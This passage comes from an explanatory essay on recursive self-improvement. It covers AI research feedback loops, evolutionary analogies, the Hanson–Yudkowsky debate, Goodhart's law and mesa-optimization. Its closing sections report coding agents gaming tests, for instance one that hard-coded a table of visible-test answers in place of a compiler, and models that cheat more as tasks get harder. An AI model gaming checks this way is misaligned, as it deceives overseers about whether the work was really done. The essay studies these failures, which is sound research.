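A step that takes a fixed time limits the pace in a similar way. Suppose each new model takes eight months of research and a four-month training run, and each model halves the research time for the next. The gaps between models are 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 months, and they never fall below four, so progress levels off at three times its original speed. If training took no time, every future model would arrive within 16 months.

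Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If a run takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. The delay would then shrink with every round. But a 30-fold gain is about 4.9 doublings, and this approach uses about 1.6 of them for speed instead of capability, so each improvement contributes less to the loop than the simple formula assumes. Eth and Davidson think that long training runs would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

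### Are chips and experiments the slow step?

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

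How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company increases its thinking a millionfold and keeps the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's model multiplies thinking by experiments, each raised to some power. If both powers are one half, research input rises 1,000-fold, and more thinking would keep raising it without limit. If thinking and experiments instead combine like the two jobs in the table, research input can at most double. The choice of formula changes the result 500-fold, and little evidence favours either one. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to settle the matter using changes in the price of researchers relative to computing, but their results were inconclusive.

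Eth and Davidson have a reasonable reply here too, which is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same kind. The reply is weaker if researchers have to test new methods on models as large as the ones they will eventually build, because those models would also be growing.

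Some evidence suggests that better methods help larger models more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better methods made the first stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8 times and 98 times. If most good ideas help only at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of ideas they could use.

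The pattern may also reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to work on methods for making the most of a small number. Researchers who knew they would never get more chips might focus on such methods and find more of them. Nobody has tested this at the leading companies, where computing power has kept growing.

The number of chips is not really fixed, either. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the loops that run through research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other fields led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks, meaning tasks that AI can't yet do, did not overturn the result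 if automation kept spreading to new tasks fast enough. The result therefore depends on assuming that AI keeps learning to do the tasks that would otherwise hold growth back.

Turning money into chips also takes time, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres, and other people can block them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

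### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to estimate how strong today's loop is. They looked for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

They followed the effect of a one-point improvement around the loop:

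1. The better model raises research effort by some fraction, *e*.
2. More research makes training more efficient. Training efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so a 1% rise in effort goes with a 1% rise in efficiency.
3. More efficient training raises the score of the next model. Across past models, doubling the effective computing has added about 4.5 points, so a rise in efficiency of *e* adds about 6.5 × *e* points.

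The loop sustains itself if one point of improvement leads to more than one further point. That requires 6.5 × *e* to exceed 1, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

The real value of *e* is hard to measure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

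At 9%, each point of improvement would lead to a bit more than half a point of further improvement, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.3 points. A loop can therefore add a lot to progress without sustaining itself. METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with this estimate, especially since the company has also been adding people and chips.

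The 9% could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the human part of research. If people account for a third of the cost of research and computing for the rest, making people four times as productive raises research effort by about 60%, or only 3% a point. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the models gave no help for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17% on the same measure, just above the threshold. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that much of the change is recent.

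In July, two of the paper's authors wrote for METR (2026) that the calibration in an earlier draft was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One experiment counts against an early explosion. METR researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, then compared their progress with that of human contributors. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People were slower to start but kept finding more, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and later models may do better. For now, agents seem to find the easiest improvements quickly and then get stuck, which would weaken the loop just as a company tried to rely on it.

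An acceleration might also remain narrow. AI could get rapidly better at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and use that skill alone to improve its own training. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and it could bring breakthroughs in mathematics while AI improved much more slowly at less clearly defined work. A narrow acceleration could also spread, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

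## What history shows about improving the improvers

The models of an AI feedback loop rest on a few years of data. Evolution and human history offer much longer records, including some changes in how improvement itself happened. Biologists can reproduce a few of those changes in the laboratory.

### Bacteria that raised their own mutation rate

Natural selection searches by keeping mutations (random errors in copying genes) that help a living thing reproduce. A gene that changes how often mutations occur therefore works at a meta level, like a rule for how many changes the baker tries.

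In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, his team moved a little of each population into fresh food. *Evolution of high mutation rates in experimental populations of E. coli* (Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski, 1997) reported that after 10,000 generations, strains that mutated roughly 10 to 100 times as often as the ancestor had taken over three of the 12 populations. These strains had faults in the genes that repair DNA.

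A faulty repair gene can spread even though most mutations that have any effect are harmful. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so they pass on all their genes together, and the faulty gene stays attached to any helpful mutation it causes. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 has the fault and mutates 100 times as often as the others. Bacteria with the fault then produce about 1% of all helpful mutations, so each helpful mutation that takes over the population has about a 1% chance of carrying the fault with it. Over 20 takeovers, the chance that this happens at least once is about 18%.

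Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) followed the same experiment for 50,000 generations and found that the fast-mutating populations adapted only somewhat faster than the rest. In a large population, helpful mutations already appear faster than they can spread, so extra ones mostly compete with each other. Wielgoss and colleagues (2013) found that later mutations in one fast-mutating population had cut its mutation rate by about half. By then the bacteria had fewer improvements left to find, but harmful mutations still reduced their fitness.

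In *Natural selection fails to optimize mutation rates for long-term adaptation on rugged fitness landscapes* (2008), Clune and colleagues tested whether selection finds the mutation rate that is best for the long run. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with errors and earn extra running time by solving logic problems. They first fixed the mutation rate at various values to see which led to the most adaptation, then let the rate itself evolve. The evolved rate ended up far below the best value in every setup, although they had chosen conditions that should have made the best rate easy to find.

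They suspected that the programs had to get worse before they could get better. To check, they built a simpler world in which every step towards the best design was an improvement, and the mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value. When they added steps that did harm before they helped, the mutation rate fell short again. This is another case of short-horizon bias, because a high mutation rate damages many offspring at once, while the benefit may come only many generations later.

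### What sex adds to the search

Suppose one yeast cell gains a mutation that helps it digest sugar, and another gains one that helps it survive cold. If the yeast reproduce without sex, the descendants of the two cells compete, and one of the mutations will probably die out. With sex, some offspring can inherit both. Sex can also separate a helpful mutation from a harmful one in the same cell.

Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) could compare the two in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*. Over about 1,000 generations, populations that sometimes had sex adapted faster than populations that never did. In the asexual populations, harmful mutations often spread because they were in the same genomes as helpful ones.

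So a change at the meta level can speed up a search, at least in a laboratory flask. But sex would also have separated Lenski's faulty repair genes from the helpful mutations they caused, making it harder for those genes to spread. Selection can improve its own workings only when a change at the meta level stays attached to its results long enough to spread with them.

### Yudkowsky's argument from protected levels

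Yudkowsky drew a much larger conclusion from cases like sex in a 2008 essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. His argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection is a simple process that produced very complicated things, such as cats. But cats don't improve natural selection, and what a cat learns is lost when it dies.
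2. On rare occasions, something that evolved did change how selection works. His examples are cells, DNA and sex. They had such large effects that biologists divide the history of life by them.
3. The human brain became a second powerful optimizer. People can design many kinds of things and pass on what they learn. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design.
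4. Writing and science changed how people use their brains, but nobody has redesigned the brain itself. It is still a protected level.
5. An AI system that could rewrite all of its own code would have no protected level doing the improving. The laws of physics would stay fixed, but they don't choose improvements.

Yudkowsky concluded that past growth is a poor guide to how fast a self-rewriting AI would improve. In his account, optimizers have mostly applied a roughly constant amount of search effort, and progress has sped up because one discovery makes others possible. Occasionally, a change such as sex or science has improved the search itself and sped up everything after it. A self-rewriting AI could keep making such changes. He accepted that an AI too weak to improve itself would achieve nothing, much like a chimpanzee with instructions to rewrite its brain. He also called the argument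 an analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions.

The claim about constant effort fits natural selection better than it fits people. There are about 2,000 times as many human brains as when farming began, so the total search effort has grown even though each brain has stayed much the same. The fifth step also describes only what an AI could change. Hyperagents could edit their own improver, but their progress still levelled off.

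### Hanson's four jumps

The economist Robin Hanson uses the term meta-innovation for innovation in how people, or other living things, try new things and spread the better ones. Starting from growth rates, Hanson (2022) argues in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* that ordinary innovation looks smooth because it consists of many small steps, while meta-innovation has come in four huge lumps. The first was the start of natural selection, which raised the rate of innovation from roughly zero. The other three each cut the doubling time sharply.

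| Era | What Hanson measures | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The largest brains on Earth | 30 million years | |
| Human culture | Population | 250,000 years | 120 times |
| Farming | Population | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | The economy | 15 years | 67 times |

Each era lasted roughly seven to 20 doublings, so Hanson expects another jump within about ten more doublings, or 150 years. If it is as large as the earlier ones, the economy will double every few weeks or months. For example, a 67-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time from 15 years to less than three months.

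He thinks all four lumps came from better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them. Reproduction spreads useful genes, and culture let people copy useful behaviour. He suggests that farming sped up growth by making people numerous and settled enough to form long-distance networks of trade, travel and conquest. He guesses that industry came from networks of scientific experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin, but he is least sure of this.

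The Indian weaving trial gives some support to the emphasis on spreading, since the plants gained a great deal from practices already standard elsewhere. But spreading and creating are hard to separate. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that natural selection and culture both produce new variations while copying old ones.

Hanson also notes that sex, language, writing and computing don't seem to have changed the growth rate when they appeared. He suggests that they were necessary for later jumps but not enough to cause them. This counts against a simple rule that a new meta level speeds up growth. His emphasis on how innovations spread has also made him doubt his prediction in *The Age of Em* that software copies of human brains would make the economy double in weeks or months. He still finds that plausible, but the speed-up would not mainly come from better ways of spreading innovations,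 so it would break the pattern.

### The exchange between them

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's essay in June 2008 with *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. He read the essay as ranking innovations by level. Under that ranking, the start of natural selection and of human culture should have increased growth the most. Cells, sex, writing and science should have increased it less, and everything else should have mattered less still.

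Hanson then compared this ranking with the fossil record. One list of the most dramatic events in that record has the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, complex single cells at 1.8 billion, sex among those cells at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. He counted perhaps two of the five as changes to how selection works, but admitted that the record is too poor to expect a close match.

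Hanson was more confident about human history. The jumps that came with humans, farming and industry seem to have been similar in size, whereas the ranking implies that the first should be much larger. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson agreed that meta-level innovations are probably more powerful, other things being equal, but thought the link was much weaker than Yudkowsky expected. He added that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't give you the wisdom to do it well. In a small example from the later STOP experiments, weaker language models made their own improvement program worse.

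Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his essay, which he had written without farming in mind. In his theory, farming mattered partly because it supported far more people, who could do more optimizing, but mainly because surplus food let some of them specialize. In a fuller answer that November, he argued that growth in population or output is a bad measure of how fast a search is going. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy could replace the old kind and still leave fewer wolves, because prey is limited.

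He would instead measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones when conditions change, and how much genetic information a species can maintain. He expected sex to increase both. The yeast experiment later supported his prediction about speed. But he thought a faster search might not be visible in the fossil record, and he said changes at the meta level were so rare that most of the record would reflect ordinary innovations making others possible.

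Hanson had already asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would speed up growth if past ones didn't line up with faster growth. In November he said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his ideas to. Yudkowsky said he was making only rough predictions, which didn't need a close fit. That is a fair defence of the theory, but if history can't count against the theory, it can't give it much support either, and the essay had relied mainly on history to make its case.

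The two also disagreed about why Engelbart's laboratory failed. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would keep using its tools to improve one another until it could take over most industries, and said the laboratory had come closest to trying this. It had advanced tools years before anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and its team broke up. This single failure fits both their explanations. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, while Yudkowsky thought the laboratory's output did too little to improve its own abilities.

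### How good the growth figures are

The debate over growth depends on figures for a distant past when nobody counted people or output. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, checked the sources of these figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He was mainly testing the economist Michael Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and he found almost no evidence for it. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long, steady acceleration.

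In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population estimates for the year 1 are too uncertain to show whether growth had sped up by 1500. The standard figures, from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*, are about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows what happens if the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher than the standard figure.

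| Population in the year 1 | Average doubling time before | Average doubling time from 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

Growth sped up if the standard figure is used, but slowed down if the higher one is. Either could be right, because a database that climate modellers use gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for that year.

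These errors matter less for Hanson's larger jumps, because no plausible mistake in the ancient figures could turn a doubling time of 15 years into one of 1,000. But the 120-fold speed-up from natural selection to culture has no clear meaning, because it compares the size of brains with the number of people. Growth has also changed a good deal within the industrial era, which Hanson treats as steady, and the era didn't begin with 15-year doublings. World output grew roughly 100-fold between 1820 and 2019, which is nearly seven doublings, or an average of one every 30 years. The most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

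Christiano made a similar point against the idea of separate eras. He argued that three periods of constant growth fit the data since 1500 very badly, and he thought steady but noisy acceleration was the simpler theory. Garfinkel replied that farming and industrial societies differ too much for one simple model to cover both, for example in their energy sources, laws, literacy rates and whether anyone does organized research. Christiano answered that these differences make a sudden jump harder to explain, because so many things would have had to change at about the same time. Garfinkel thought some of these changes could have triggered others, as when high wages in England encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines that ran on cheap coal. He considered the two views about equally plausible.

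### Acceleration without a new level

The economist David Roodman built the most careful model of smooth acceleration in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In his model, doubling world output raises the growth rate by about 46%, apart from a small allowance for depreciation, and random shocks push growth up or down at every moment. Each shock has lasting effects, so a plague could delay an invention by centuries.

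Roodman prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BC. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range it predicts. If the trend continued, output would become infinite, most likely around 2047. Lowering all the ancient figures in line with their uncertainty moved the date only to 2050, and raising them moved it only to 2043. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it could speed up greatly or collapse.

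There is good reason to be wary of such dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had begun to slow within about ten years.

The model matters here because it produces acceleration without any change in how people innovate. More output supports more people and more research, which lead to more ideas and then more output. Farming and industry could be periods when this loop happened to run fast. Garfinkel objected that theories of this kind seem to imply that billions of hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do, though he admitted that this was an unfair way to stretch them. Roodman replied that "technology" in these theories usually includes institutions and culture. That makes the theory more believable, but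 it also means that better methods of innovation could be counted as "technology". Growth figures alone can't separate the effect of more people searching from the effect of better ways to search.

Roodman's model also doesn't fit perfectly. When he gave it only the data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than it predicted, a result with about a one-in-ten chance under the model. The model is also hard to square with income per person in the United States, which has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820 without speeding up. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may be best seen as coming in episodes, possibly all of them in the past. But he pointed out that Hanson's episodes imply much the same future as his own curve. If output in the next era doubles in days or weeks, the era after it could arrive within days.

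### What four events can support

Hanson's four events include only three transitions between eras of growth, because the first event, the start of natural selection, didn't end an earlier era. If each era lasted as long as his figures suggest, the three transitions took place over about 35 doublings, and about seven more doublings have passed since the last one. If a transition is equally likely in every doubling, this gives about a 50% chance of one in the next ten. But with only three examples, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 14% to 88%. Hanson's forecast that the next transition will come within roughly 150 years is therefore too confident, especially since ten doublings would take 190 years at the most recent pace.

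Garfinkel thinks that even people who see just two jumps in human history should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though he sets no time limit. That seems reasonable, and it is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay near its present rate forever.

The events are much weaker evidence about what causes a jump. Hanson infers from a speedup in growth that a great meta-innovation happened, and then looks for a likely cause, so the jumps can't serve as evidence that meta-innovations cause jumps. To test that, someone would have to list the candidates first, by how much they changed the way people or genes search, and then check how growth changed. Sex, language, writing and computing were all large changes by that measure, but none had a visible effect on growth at the time.

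More examples would help, and farming may provide some, because people invented it separately in several parts of the world. Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains as a rough guide to population. They suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions. The researchers often link these surges to the start of intensive farming, but Garfinkel doesn't know whether they identified that start independently or chose it because population had begun to rise. Roodman considered testing his model on the Americas before contact with Europe, but the main source has only seven population estimates from 10,000 BC to 1500.

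None of this would test Yudkowsky's main claim directly. By his own account, no past optimizer could rewrite all of itself, so there is no earlier case to compare with.

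## How goals change as they pass down the levels

A faster stack is useful only if it keeps improving what the people at the top care about. Suppose the bakery's investor wants bread that people are glad they bought. She can't measure that, so she judges the owner by profit. The owner judges each manager by weekly sales, and the manager judges the baker by how many loaves sell before noon. Each measure is a proxy, or stand-in, for what somebody wants. The baker works towards the third proxy and may never hear about the original goal.

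### How the loss adds up

Suppose each proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal or proxy directly above it, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If the errors at each step are independent, the correlations multiply, so the correlation between the real goal and the last of *n* proxies is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

Now suppose the baker keeps the 1% of recipes that score highest on the last proxy. If everything follows a bell curve, those recipes average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. Multiplying that by the correlation between the proxy and the real goal gives their average on the real goal.

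| Steps from the real goal | Correlation with it | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.67 | 3.96 |
| One | 0.90 | 2.40 | 3.56 |
| Three | 0.73 | 1.94 | 2.89 |
| Six | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.10 |

After six steps, selection still helps, and stricter selection helps more. But selection has become very inefficient. To do as well with the sixth proxy as the top 1% does with the first, the baker would have to pick the top-scoring recipe out of about 115,000.

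The calculation also assumes that each level has access only to the proxy directly above it. If every level used profit, the stack would lose accuracy only once. If the proxies were all biased in the same direction, for example towards sweeter bread, the errors would build up faster than the table shows. An investor who sometimes asked customers whether they liked the bread could correct the baker directly.

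### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, following an earlier paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The table shows the mildest, called regressional, in which the winners' scores are partly due to luck. In the extremal kind, selection reaches cases where the old pattern no longer holds. Customers may like slightly sweeter bread but dislike bread that is half sugar. In the causal kind, somebody changes the proxy without changing what it stood for, as when a baker hears that good shops have long queues and slows down the till to create one. In the adversarial kind, somebody games the measure, as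 when a manager buys her own loaves. The extremal kind is especially worrying because a proxy can work well under weak optimization and then fail with little or no warning.

Even random errors can do more harm than the table suggests if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose a chain scores a million recipes, and a faulty till adds 10 standard deviations to the scores of 100 of them at random. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.9, and the top 1% of recipes average 2.38 on real quality, almost as good as before. But the top 0.01% are the 100 recipes with the fault, and they are no better than recipes chosen at random.

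El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. They treated the measure as the real goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure becomes less useful among the top candidates only very slowly. But if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates, so that stricter selection makes the real result worse.

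They also suggest a rule for when to stop. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. That is far too cautious as a general rule. In the example of the faulty till, stopping at the top 49% would give an average quality of 0.73 instead of 2.38. The rule comes from a case where errors have a heavy tail and the goal has a ceiling. In another of their cases, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm appears only when selection is as strict as about one in four million. The shape of the errors matters more than the correlation, but people usually know much less about the shape.

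AI companies face this problem when they train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will like. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while being no more useful than before. The errors looked light-tailed in the reward models they measured, which is reassuring about those models, but future sources of reward could still have heavy-tailed errors.

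Both papers' main results assume that errors are independent of the goal. This assumption is often false, since an elaborate plan may be both more ambitious and harder to judge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the errors both have light tails, but they built a heavy-tailed example in which too much optimization does harm.

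Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful case is the plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that training never meets its objective perfectly, the objective never fully captures what the developers want, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are some evidence that it isn't.

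### Optimizers that produce other optimizers

A goal can also change without anybody choosing a bad proxy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a search for a system that performs well might find one that is itself an optimizer. This is called mesa-optimization, from a Greek word for "below". The optimizer appears at the lower level because having one helps with the task, whereas in meta-optimization somebody sets out to improve an optimizer.

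"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "optimizer" more narrowly than most writing on stacked levels of improvement. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system internally searches through possibilities, using an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer is the person who designed the cap, because the cap doesn't search for ways to hold the water in.

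In their main example, training rewards a program for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so a program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward. If the next maze has blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the program that looks for red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will head for a red object instead of a door.

The outer alignment problem is how to make the reward match what the programmers want. The inner alignment problem is how to make the goal inside the trained program match the reward, and it would remain even if the reward were a perfect proxy for what the programmers want.

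The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving offspring, and produced brains that can plan. But people mostly plan for things like food, comfort, sex and love, which used to go along with having children. With contraception, they can have sex without having children. The idea is older than the word "mesa-optimization". *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted to a mailing list in 2003.

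It's debatable how much this example proves. Hubinger and colleagues offer it only as an evocative analogy and say it would not survive intense scrutiny. Natural selection doesn't reliably increase any single quantity, so there may be no exact objective for people to depart from. It also shaped genes, which only roughly determine how a brain will develop, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly and can correct them millions of times. Learning within a person's lifetime might be a closer match for training. The example does show that a search for one thing can produce a capable planner that pursues another, but not how often AI training will do this.

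*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small mistake of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a funder gives a scientist 1,000 points for each discovery and 50 points for every month she still holds a grant. A discovery uses up the grant, and winning another takes 100 months. A scientist who makes discoveries whenever she can averages about 10 points a month, while one who never spends the grant gets 50. The scientist therefore scores highest by making no discoveries, even though the funder valued the grant only slightly and because it leads to them.

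### Whether the problem repeats at every level

If one optimizer can produce another with a different goal, the second might produce a third whose goal is different again. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time somebody passes it on. Natural selection produced people who want happiness and food. One of those people might build an AI system to make as many paper clips as possible, and that system might produce another with a different goal.

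The essay also gives a version with the maze. Training rewards a program for reaching the exit, which is always 10 squares across and 10 up, so the program learns to head for that square. While running, it builds a route-finder that gets as far as possible from the start. In a larger maze, the route-finder would go past that square, and the square might not be the exit.

A good objection is that an optimizer competent enough to build another has a strong reason not to build one that works against it. The essay answered that the danger comes from systems of middling competence, which can build a powerful optimizer but can't yet control it, or can't see that building it is a mistake. It therefore recommended avoiding optimizers of this kind. One reader replied that systems that plan will be more useful, so people will build them anyway. In 2023 the essay's author added a note calling it confused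 and saying that avoiding such optimizers now sounded like never building powerful AI.

The recommendation looks weak, but the part about middling competence still seems right. It may even apply to very capable systems, because a builder has to check something that could be more capable than itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that such checking runs into limits on what any program can prove about other programs. Trying many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score doesn't avoid the difficulty if whatever proposes the candidates can adapt to the scoring method.

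So the problem can recur at each level, but the 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> formula is a poor guide to how much is lost because it treats each error as random. A capable builder may catch errors that a simple training process would miss, and a capable successor may hide them.

### Shlegeris's conjecture and advertising

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris conjectured that many social institutions work well only while the optimization behind them is weak. Their incentives are a fairly good approximation of what people want, which is enough until people get too good at responding to them. He thought this optimization was getting much stronger as the population grew, communication improved and companies could afford to make a wider range of products. His examples included marketing, politics, lobbying and news.

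He found it quite plausible that people can't maintain a good society above some population size, especially with modern technology. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the United States is already above that size and will crumble within fifty years as a result. He was extremely unconfident about all of this and said his concrete claims might all be wrong.

A baker who paints one sign a year can do little more than tell people what she sells, but an online advertiser can try thousands of versions of an advertisement and keep the ones that get the most clicks. People click partly because they want the product and partly because the advertisement exploits mistakes in their judgement. The more versions the advertiser tries, the more the winning ones may owe their clicks to those mistakes.

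Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a website funded by advertising. The site's value is the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four can't add up to more than 100. The website's software takes only the first two into account. The table shows one possible path, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

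| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | What the software sees | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

This is the pattern Shlegeris described. Optimization helps at first, because the site was neglecting revenue and engagement, and then it does harm. But the conflict follows from the model's assumption that resources are limited and every gain uses some of them. On a badly run site, a better ranking might improve all four at once.

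El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The test for choosing a system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the real score, but the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a real score of only 986. The best real score was 56,539. They note that a toy example like this is not compelling evidence about actual platforms. Critics have argued that systems which maximize clicks promote misinformation and anger, but that claim leaves out other effects, including what users gain.

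Buyers also correct advertisers, since someone tricked into buying a bad loaf from a bakery probably won't come back. The conjecture should therefore fit best where people buy something once or can't tell afterwards whether it helped, as with many vitamin pills. Advertising makes a narrow version of the conjecture believable, in which stronger optimization for clicks can hurt buyers when their later experience has little effect on which advertisements survive. Showing that advertising as a whole has gone from helpful to harmful would require measuring how much buyers benefit as targeting gets better, and neither model includes that measurement.

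### AI systems that work for the score

Researchers can test this more directly with AI systems by keeping a second score hidden from the system. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging in size from a program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would check both in one query.

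All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. The gap was 43 to 48 percentage points for the agent Claude Code. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. In place of a real compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more search steps didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

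In *SpecBench*, models that were better at general knowledge had smaller gaps. By contrast, *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more on coding tasks changed so that no honest solution could pass the tests. The two results probably measure different things. A weak programmer who tries honestly will also pass simple tests and fail harder ones, so some of the gap in *SpecBench* likely comes from lack of skill. In *ImpossibleBench*, a pass can only mean cheating, and stronger models may simply be better at finding a way to cheat. Greater ability seems to reduce a model's need to cheat on tasks it can do, without removing its tendency to cheat on tasks it can't.

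The results in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fit this explanation. Five models played text games in which researchers could confirm any cheating, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to follow the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it. When models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated tended to do it again.

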